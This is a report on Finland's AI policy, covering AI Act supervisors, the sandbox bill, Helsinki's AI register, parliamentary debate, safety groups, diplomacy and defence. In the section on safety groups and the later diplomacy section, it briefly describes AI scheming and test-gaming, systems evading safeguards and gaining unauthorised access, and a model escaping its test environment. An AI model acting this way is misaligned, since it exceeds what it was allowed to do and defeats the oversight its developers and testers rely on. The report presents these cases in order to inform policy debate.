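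Since February 2025 the AI Act has also required employers to make sure staff who use AI know enough about it. According to IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments, the Commission proposed that it and the member states promote such knowledge instead of enforcing a vaguely defined duty on companies. Either way, the Finnish board can't fine an employer over untrained staff, because the Finnish act sets no fine for that.

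### Three cases

If a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, the Data Protection Ombudsman supervises both the maker and the retailer, because hiring is on the list of sensitive uses. From 2 December 2027 the maker will need a risk management system, technical documentation and clear instructions. The retailer will have to monitor the software and keep its logs for at least six months. If either fails to comply, the Ombudsman can order a correction and propose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

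Until then the Ombudsman has to rely on data protection law, unless the software also infers applicants' emotions from a video interview. The Ombudsman can act against that today, because the ban on inferring emotions at work already applies and the Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment. If a city used the same software, the board could fine the maker but not the city.

Fimea supervises software that looks for fractures in X-ray images. Such software is normally a medical device, and it counts as high-risk if EU rules require an outside body to assess it before sale. Fimea also designates the bodies that do these assessments. The AI Act's requirements will apply from 2 August 2028, but the maker already has to meet the older rules on medical devices. Once the new rules apply, a hospital that notices a serious incident must tell the maker and Fimea.

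The main AI Act duty already applies in only one of the three cases, the deepfake. Since 2 August 2026, a company that publishes a realistic AI video of a well-known doctor recommending its vitamins has had to disclose that the video is artificial. Anyone who sees the video without a label can report it to Traficom, which can order the company to add one and propose a fine. The duty does not cover a private person's joke among friends or a cartoon that nobody would mistake for real.

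The maker of the video tool has a separate duty to mark its output in a way that software can detect. Tools on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as Traficom explained in *More transparency now required when AI is used* (2026).

The European Commission, rather than Traficom, supervises the largest services. It handles the transparency duties when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and when AI is connected to very large platforms such as Facebook and X. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, also shifts supervision towards the Commission. The EU has classified ChatGPT as a large search engine under that law and required changes by the end of 2026, so a Finn's complaint about ChatGPT may well have to be resolved in Brussels. Rajapinta's *Digipalvelusäädös alkaa suitsia tekoälypalveluita* (2026), a post on a Finnish social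 scientists' blog, discusses whether the Digital Services Act will matter more than the AI Act for controlling AI services.

Finnish supervisors have had little to enforce so far. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the board can punish only breaches committed since 1 January 2026. The transparency duties have applied for four months, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. In August 2026, Traficom wrote about guidance and about handling reports from the public, but mentioned no orders or fines.

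### Many supervisors or one

The argument for dividing supervision among several authorities is that they already know their fields. Wille Rydman, then minister of economic affairs, told parliament that Finland had organised product supervision this way for years. Finance companies agreed, and Karvinen (2025) wrote for their association in *FA tukee hajautettua toimivallanjakoa, joka hyödyntää viranomaisten sektorikohtaista osaamista* that the Financial Supervisory Authority knows the sector best. A bank that already answers to that authority for its lending can discuss its credit-scoring software with the same people. Other experts told the Commerce Committee that the model would keep any one agency from being overloaded.

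This argument is strongest for products. Fimea already knows how medical devices fail, while a new AI agency would have to learn. The argument is weaker for the list of sensitive uses, where the Data Protection Ombudsman is responsible for AI in schools, hiring, policing, migration and courts. The office knows personal data well but does not specialize in teaching or border control.

Critics told the committee that the model was expensive and administratively heavy, and they worried that the rules would not be interpreted consistently. The single board addresses part of that worry because it alone will impose fines, but eight bodies will still give advice and order corrections to AI systems.

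Money is the more pressing problem. In the debate recorded in Riksdagen's *Punkt i protokollet PR 50/2025 rd* (2025), the MP Jaana Strandman said the authorities had estimated that they would need about €2 million to get started and about €5 million a year once supervision was fully running. Divided among the ten authorities in the bill, the annual sum is about half a million euros each, enough for a handful of specialists. The government gave them no new money at first and told them to move funds from other work. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Social Democrat who had helped to write the AI Act as a member of the European Parliament, called it senseless to give authorities EU duties without resources. She argued that companies without advice would put off using AI, and that this delay, not the regulation, would hold back growth.

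Mikko Polvinen of the Finns Party feared the opposite, that Finland would build a heavier apparatus than the EU required. With no extra money, that seems unlikely for now. The authorities told the Commerce Committee that they needed more funding. The committee agreed that such spending should count as an investment in Finland's AI capability, but left the financing unchanged. The Omnibus has since given the authorities more time to prepare, though they still need funding for staff.

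The model can also confuse ordinary people. A woman who suspects that recruitment software rejected her because of her sex could turn to the Data Protection Ombudsman about the software, the Ombudsman for Equality about the discrimination, or the occupational safety authority about the employer. Traficom can advise the authorities on which of them should respond, but the act does not make it responsible for receiving complaints about every AI problem.

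### The sandbox bill

The same question of who does what has slowed Finland's second AI law. The AI Act requires each country to offer a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can develop and test AI systems with advice from the authorities. A start-up with a new diagnostic tool, for example, would apply for a place, agree on a test plan, run the tests and leave with a clearer idea of whether the tool complies with the law.

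The Ministry of Economic Affairs published a draft bill in April 2025. Commenters asked for a clearer division of tasks, according to the minutes of the ministry's working group, *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 31. kokous* (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, 2026). In February 2026, the group responded by giving Traficom overall responsibility. The market surveillance authority for the field could suspend a test, but only Traficom could end it permanently. The Data Protection Ombudsman would also have a role at every stage, because EU law requires it.

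The working group also discussed which authority's advice should protect a company from fines, according to other minutes from Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö (2026). The question arises mainly because Finland has several supervisors, so a company could follow Traficom's advice in good faith and still find that the Data Protection Ombudsman disagrees.

The bill has been delayed repeatedly. In September 2025 the ministry planned to send it to parliament in spring 2026, according to slides by Laitinen (2025). By February 2026 the planned date was late August. In mid-October Hannes Snellman expected the bill to go to parliament that month, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The EU now requires sandboxes by August 2027, and Finland can still meet that deadline. But bills that parliament has not finished lapse at an election, and the next election is in spring 2027. If the bill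 lapses, the next government will have only a few months to start again before the deadline.

### Helsinki's AI register

Helsinki opened a public register of its AI systems in September 2020, long before any law required such disclosure. It launched the register at the same time as Amsterdam and used software from the Finnish company Saidot. Entries explain in plain language what a system does, what data it uses and how it processes them. They also describe the risks, the measures against discrimination and the human oversight, and give a contact for questions. Early entries included chatbots that answered questions about parking and maternity clinics.

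That is much more than most cities offer users of such services. But listing is voluntary, so when a system is missing, a reader can't tell whether it does not exist or the city has not entered it.

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised both cities' registers in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). They warned that a register that lists only a few systems can become "ethics theatre", which makes AI in government look harmless while the worst damage happens in welfare and similar fields. A voluntary register lets a city include systems that are easy to publish, such as a parking chatbot, and leave out harder ones, such as a system that picks out families for investigation.

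The criticism applies less to Helsinki than to Amsterdam in one respect, because Finland's police and main benefits agency are national bodies and would not appear in a city's register. But Helsinki runs schools, health care and child protection, where a missing entry would matter.

The AI Act will make part of this compulsory. From December 2027, public authorities will have to register their use of most listed high-risk systems in an EU database, although entries on policing and migration will be in a section closed to the public. Most chatbots will not have to be in the database, so people will still need to look for them in Helsinki's own register.

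## What do Finland's parliament, safety groups and diplomats say about the risks of AI?

The AI Act and its supervisors mostly deal with products and services that people already use or soon will. Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, has a Committee for the Future that considers longer-term questions. It started in 1993 as a temporary body, became permanent in 2000 and has 17 members. Unlike other committees, which spend most of their time on bills, it handles very few. Once in every electoral term the government gives parliament a report on the future, and the committee drafts the reply. Between reports it commissions studies and sends non-binding opinions to other committees.

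### The Committee for the Future

AI has been a regular subject for the committee since 2018. That year two futures researchers, Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi, assessed 100 new technologies for it and expected neural networks and deep learning to change the world most by 2037. A similar study from 2013 did not use the term AI. Its closest entry was "self-organising data", then at the prototype stage.

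In 2021 the committee questioned an AI system at one of its meetings. Linturi had set up two characters on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT. One was an expert who stressed sustainable development, and the other was an entrepreneur excited about technology. Members sent them written questions and discussed the answers over an audio link. Both characters used the same source material but gave very different answers, which showed members how a short description can change the advice a model gives. The committee concluded that the answers depend entirely on the values people program into the system. This slightly overstates the point, because the text a model learns from also matters.

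After this trial the committee asked researchers for an overview that politicians and the public could read. It published the result as *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future") by Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues (2022). The chapters cover subjects such as health care, data security and self-driving vehicles, and most end with messages or proposals for decision makers. Teemu Roos, the computer scientist behind Elements of AI, wrote on what everyone should know about the technology.

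In the preface the committee also repeated advice it had given in 2018. It considered experimentation the best approach while technology was moving faster than the law, as long as someone examined the ethics and turned the lessons into legislation. It wanted the EU to have its own expertise in algorithms, so that public authorities would not depend on opaque systems bought from elsewhere. It wanted people to be able to decide who may use data about them.

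The committee discussed the security risks of AI in its 2021 opinion on the government's foreign and security policy. Experts had told it that AI would soon be able to hold millions of conversations on social media at once, with people who would struggle to notice that they were talking to a machine. More than a year before ChatGPT made AI disinformation a familiar worry, the committee listed it, along with autonomous weapons and the growing power of global companies, among the questions that needed closer analysis.

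### The futures report of 2025

The government's latest futures report looks ahead to 2045. Its first part, from 2025, starts from 14 uncertainties, including China, migration and technological change. Each has several possible paths, which officials combined into four scenarios: a world of cooperation, a world of technology giants, a world of blocs and a world that is breaking down. They also added "wild cards", surprising events that could upset any of the four. The scenarios are a way to check whether a policy would still make sense in different futures.

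In February 2026, Parliament's employment and equality committee (Työelämä- ja tasa-arvovaliokunta) sent the Committee for the Future its view in *Valiokunnan lausunto TyVL 1/2026 vp* (2026). The employment committee's members came from seven parties, and none registered a dissent. They thought Finland could be one of the leaders in using AI, but only if workplaces taught far more people to use it. At the time, mainly managers and specialists used it. About half of Finnish companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, one of the highest shares in the EU.

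The committee's main fear was that the workforce would split into digital forerunners, people who just about cope and people who drop out. Its experts cited American evidence that junior jobs were becoming scarcer in some occupations highly exposed to AI. In Finland, the number of office and customer service workers fell by more than a quarter between 2010 and 2022, while the number of specialists grew by almost a third. About 30% of large companies and 15% of smaller ones said they had cut staff because of digitalisation.

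These Finnish figures are weak evidence about AI in particular, because the survey question on staff cuts covered digitalisation as a whole and almost all of the fall in office work came before ChatGPT. The committee also warned against using AI to watch employees. This was a precaution, as very few Finnish companies used AI to monitor or assess staff.

The committee considered the power of technology giants a challenge to democracy and called transparent AI and technological independence critical goals. It kept to its own field and did not discuss whether people could lose control of very advanced systems. A few small organisations outside parliament have given that question more attention.

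### Tutke, Effective Altruism Finland and PauseAI

Tutke, the Finnish Center for Safe AI, started in 2024 as a non-profit network of researchers, policymakers and technology professionals, and its director is Mikko Hemmi. On 7 October 2026 it launched 15 policy recommendations for the coming election at Oodi, Helsinki's central library, with a panel discussion on Finland and advancing AI. Tutke's *Finland's AI Decisions 2027* says the group chose this timing because the election would influence how Finland prepares for the risks of AI.

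Vili Kohonen, who presented the recommendations, also works for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how advanced AI could cause suffering on a very large scale. Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who opened the event, also works for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Through them, Tutke has ties to an international research community that takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

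Their public talks give a fair idea of what worries them. Kohonen spoke at Aalto University about dangers ranging from misuse, where people use AI to do harm, to misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Effective Altruism Finland's announcement, *Catastrophic Risks from AI*, also lists a talk by Mia Hopman of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Her topic is scheming, in which an AI agent appears to cooperate while secretly working towards something else. A scheming agent could behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test, so a good result would be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

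In a talk announced in Effective Altruism Finland's *AI Arms Races*, Hemmi looked at what nuclear deterrence, arms control and past crises can teach about avoiding an AI arms race. If two great powers each fear that the other will get a decisive advantage from AI, both have a reason to hurry and skip safety checks. The comparison with nuclear weapons is useful but limited, because a dangerous AI model is a file that someone can copy, which makes it harder for inspectors to count than missiles.

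Effective Altruism Finland organised both talks as part of a lecture series at Aalto. It belongs to a movement that tries to work out which problems are most pressing and how to solve them most effectively. Someone could agree with these speakers about the risks and still disagree about what a small country should do.

PauseAI, an international campaign that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a pause in the development of the most powerful models. According to PauseAI, its national groups usually have their own website and legal entity, and rely mostly on volunteers to lobby, hold protests and contact journalists. There is little information about PauseAI activity in Finland. Longterm Wiki lists 16 national chapters, including one in Sweden but none in Finland. The largest recent Finnish protests connected with AI were the marches against data centres.

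### Positions before the 2027 election

The parties and business groups talk much more about productivity. The Centre Party led the government that commissioned the 2017 strategy, and Mika Lintilä is one of its politicians. Its November 2025 paper, Keskusta (2025), begins with the party's part in creating Finnish AI policy, then discusses productivity, skills, data centres, and small and medium-sized firms, where the party sees the greatest potential for growth. The party will pick the goals of its election programme from this and other policy papers.

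In a draft statement from spring 2026, *Kaikki suomalaiset on pidettävä mukana tekoälykehityksessä* ("All Finns must be kept on board in AI development"), the Keskusta party wanted Finland to wake up to AI's threats as well as its opportunities, but it expected AI to reduce bureaucracy and free people for more productive work. It gave the example of Konnevesi, a small municipality in central Finland, where AI cut the time for handling private road grants from months to a few days.

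In its aims for the next government, the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK, 2026) argued that economic growth depends on the ability to use digital technology and AI. It wanted public authorities to adopt AI systematically and lawmakers to remove legal obstacles to new technology. Teknologiateollisuus (2026) argued that the law should change because current legislation dates from a time when people made decisions without help from machines. The association wanted a long-term national programme and practical trials, because an ageing population and a shortage of workers will make public services harder to staff.

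This argument has some merit, since AuroraAI ran into legal obstacles of this kind and a slow decision also harms the person waiting for it. But some obstacles protect people. If software misreads an application for a road grant, the road association can complain and probably get its money a few weeks later. A mistake in a child protection or residence permit decision can do damage that a later correction cannot repair. A general promise to remove obstacles does not specify which decisions should still take longer.

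Business groups and safety campaigners disagree less than their language suggests, because they are often talking about different AI systems. Konnevesi can use AI to speed up its road grants while the EU demands stricter tests for the next generation of frontier models, the most capable ones. The two groups' aims would conflict if stricter rules delayed models that Finnish companies want to use, or if ministries had to choose between funding adoption and funding people who understand the dangers.

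Fingo, the network of Finnish development organisations, gave more attention to rules than EK, which started from the goal of growth and treated much of the law as something to remove. Fingo's May memo, *Politiikkamuistio* (2026), has one chapter on the treaties, guidelines and laws that govern AI and another with recommendations on how to develop, govern and use it.

Sitra, a public innovation fund that answers to parliament, wanted to learn what people hoped and feared about AI in public services. Its discussion *Mitä mieltä tekoälystä, Suomi?* ("What do you think about AI, Finland?") drew 6,500 participants. It was not meant to produce recommendations, so neither EK nor Tutke can claim the participants as supporters. Sitra (2026) also describes an unusual second purpose, to test whether a broad discussion about values could provide material for building language models. This fits the Committee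 for the Future's 2021 observation that two characters with different values gave different answers. A model that learned from thousands of Finns might reflect more than one outlook, although someone would still have to decide what to do when those outlooks conflict.

### From light regulation to a call for control

Finland has usually favoured fairly light EU regulation of AI. In 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Finland joined Denmark and 12 other member states in a paper that asked for high-risk status to be the exception. Finland is also covered by the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights through the EU, which signed the convention in 2024 and implements it mainly through the AI Act.

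Finland's leaders now ask for much more on the most advanced models. In September 2026 President Alexander Stubb, who leads foreign policy together with the government, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal. They said they were responding to recent events in which AI systems had got around the safeguards in tests, exploited security holes and gained access to real computer systems without permission.

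The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

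Prime Minister Petteri Orpo also signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), as did the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. None of its 22 signatories is from the United States or China, where companies build nearly all of the strongest models. The text sets no deadlines and does not specify which capabilities should trigger a meeting. It is best read as an attempt by smaller countries to put the subject on the agenda of larger ones.

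The attempt had some follow-up. In Paris on 9 November, Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. The companies' participation matters because they would have to do much of the testing.

Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen's September address, *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, referred to a model that had reportedly hacked its way out of its test environment that summer. She stressed that it had no malicious intent and had pursued its task further than its designers expected. To catch such cases, she proposed "a network rather than a bureaucracy", in which companies, national safety institutes, security authorities and independent researchers would test models and warn each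 other.

Valtonen said she did not mean another large institution, while Stubb and Orpo had just asked the UN to explore one. The two ideas can work together, because a network can find a dangerous flaw quickly and an institution can then bring governments together to negotiate. But a network has no power over a company that ignores its warning. Valtonen also said that a rule without accountability is only hope, which seems to support having an institution.

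She also wanted Europe to treat computing power as an essential supply, like the grain, fuel and medicine that Finland stores for emergencies. Computers go out of date too quickly to stockpile for decades, so the equivalent would be an agreement with close allies on which capacity must stay available in a crisis. In her view, Europe does not need to build the most advanced models itself, as long as nobody else can switch off a system it depends on.

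In September Valtonen also appointed eight experts to study what AI means for Finland's foreign and security policy. Patrik Gayer of NestAI, a Finnish company that develops AI for defence, chaired the group. The other members included Samuel Kaski of FCAI and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*.

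The group delivered its report on 30 November, and its advice on industry made the headlines. It recommended that Finland prepare 50 sites to lease to data centre projects, according to Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026). A team at the Prime Minister's Office would negotiate with municipalities so that companies would not have to approach each authority separately. The experts argued that Finland's clean electricity and cool climate were only a temporary advantage, because builders currently choose whichever place lets them start soonest. They advised against using cheap electricity to attract projects. Three weeks earlier, marchers had also asked for national coordination of data centres, but they wanted it to limit building.

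### Military AI and NATO

Finland had a position on autonomous weapons before it joined NATO. In 2022 it joined six other European countries in proposing to ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. In 2023 it voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons and backed a non-binding, US-led political declaration on responsible military use of AI.

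Joining NATO in April 2023 did not force Finland to change this position. NATO's own AI principles include obeying the law, keeping people responsible and being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. But membership adds pressure to adopt military AI faster, since Finnish forces have to work with allies that use it. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argued that European members also need to be able to use advanced models in defence without the United States.

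Finland took a small step in that direction on 30 June 2026, when its defence ministry signed a letter of intent with the Estonian Defence Forces and NestAI on sharing knowledge, training and developing AI together. The letter commits no money, according to Puolustusvoimat's *Finland and Estonia Launch Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2026). The chair of the foreign minister's expert group therefore works for a company, NestAI, with an interest in defence policy.

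Finland still engages with the United States, however. A few days earlier, it had attended the Pax Silica summit in Washington, where partner countries discussed AI and trusted supply chains (Valtioneuvosto, 2026).

Finland's return to landmines has raised doubts about its call for AI control. The country left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in January 2026 and plans to buy a million of them for €100 million. Zaghloul (2026) compared the two policies in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*. Finland has a long border with Russia, and its government decided that it could no longer be bound by a ban that Russia had never joined. American and Chinese leaders could use the same reasoning about AI. This shows why verification is the hardest part of Finland's appeal, though it does not make the appeal wrong. A state will accept limits more easily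 if it can check that its rivals observe them too.

### UMAI

On 13 October 2026, the Ministry for Foreign Affairs also began a pilot of UMAI, an AI assistant for its own work that can process classified material. If an official pasted a restricted document into an ordinary chatbot, the text could end up on a foreign company's servers. UMAI runs in a secure environment approved for level IV, the lowest of Finland's four security classes, according to Helsinki Times' *Foreign Ministry introduces secure AI system for classified government data* (2026).

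A diplomat could therefore use it for a restricted memo but not for a secret one. The low limit seems sensible for a pilot. A secure environment keeps documents from leaking, but a language model can still leave an important sentence out of a summary, so officials have to compare the summary with the original.
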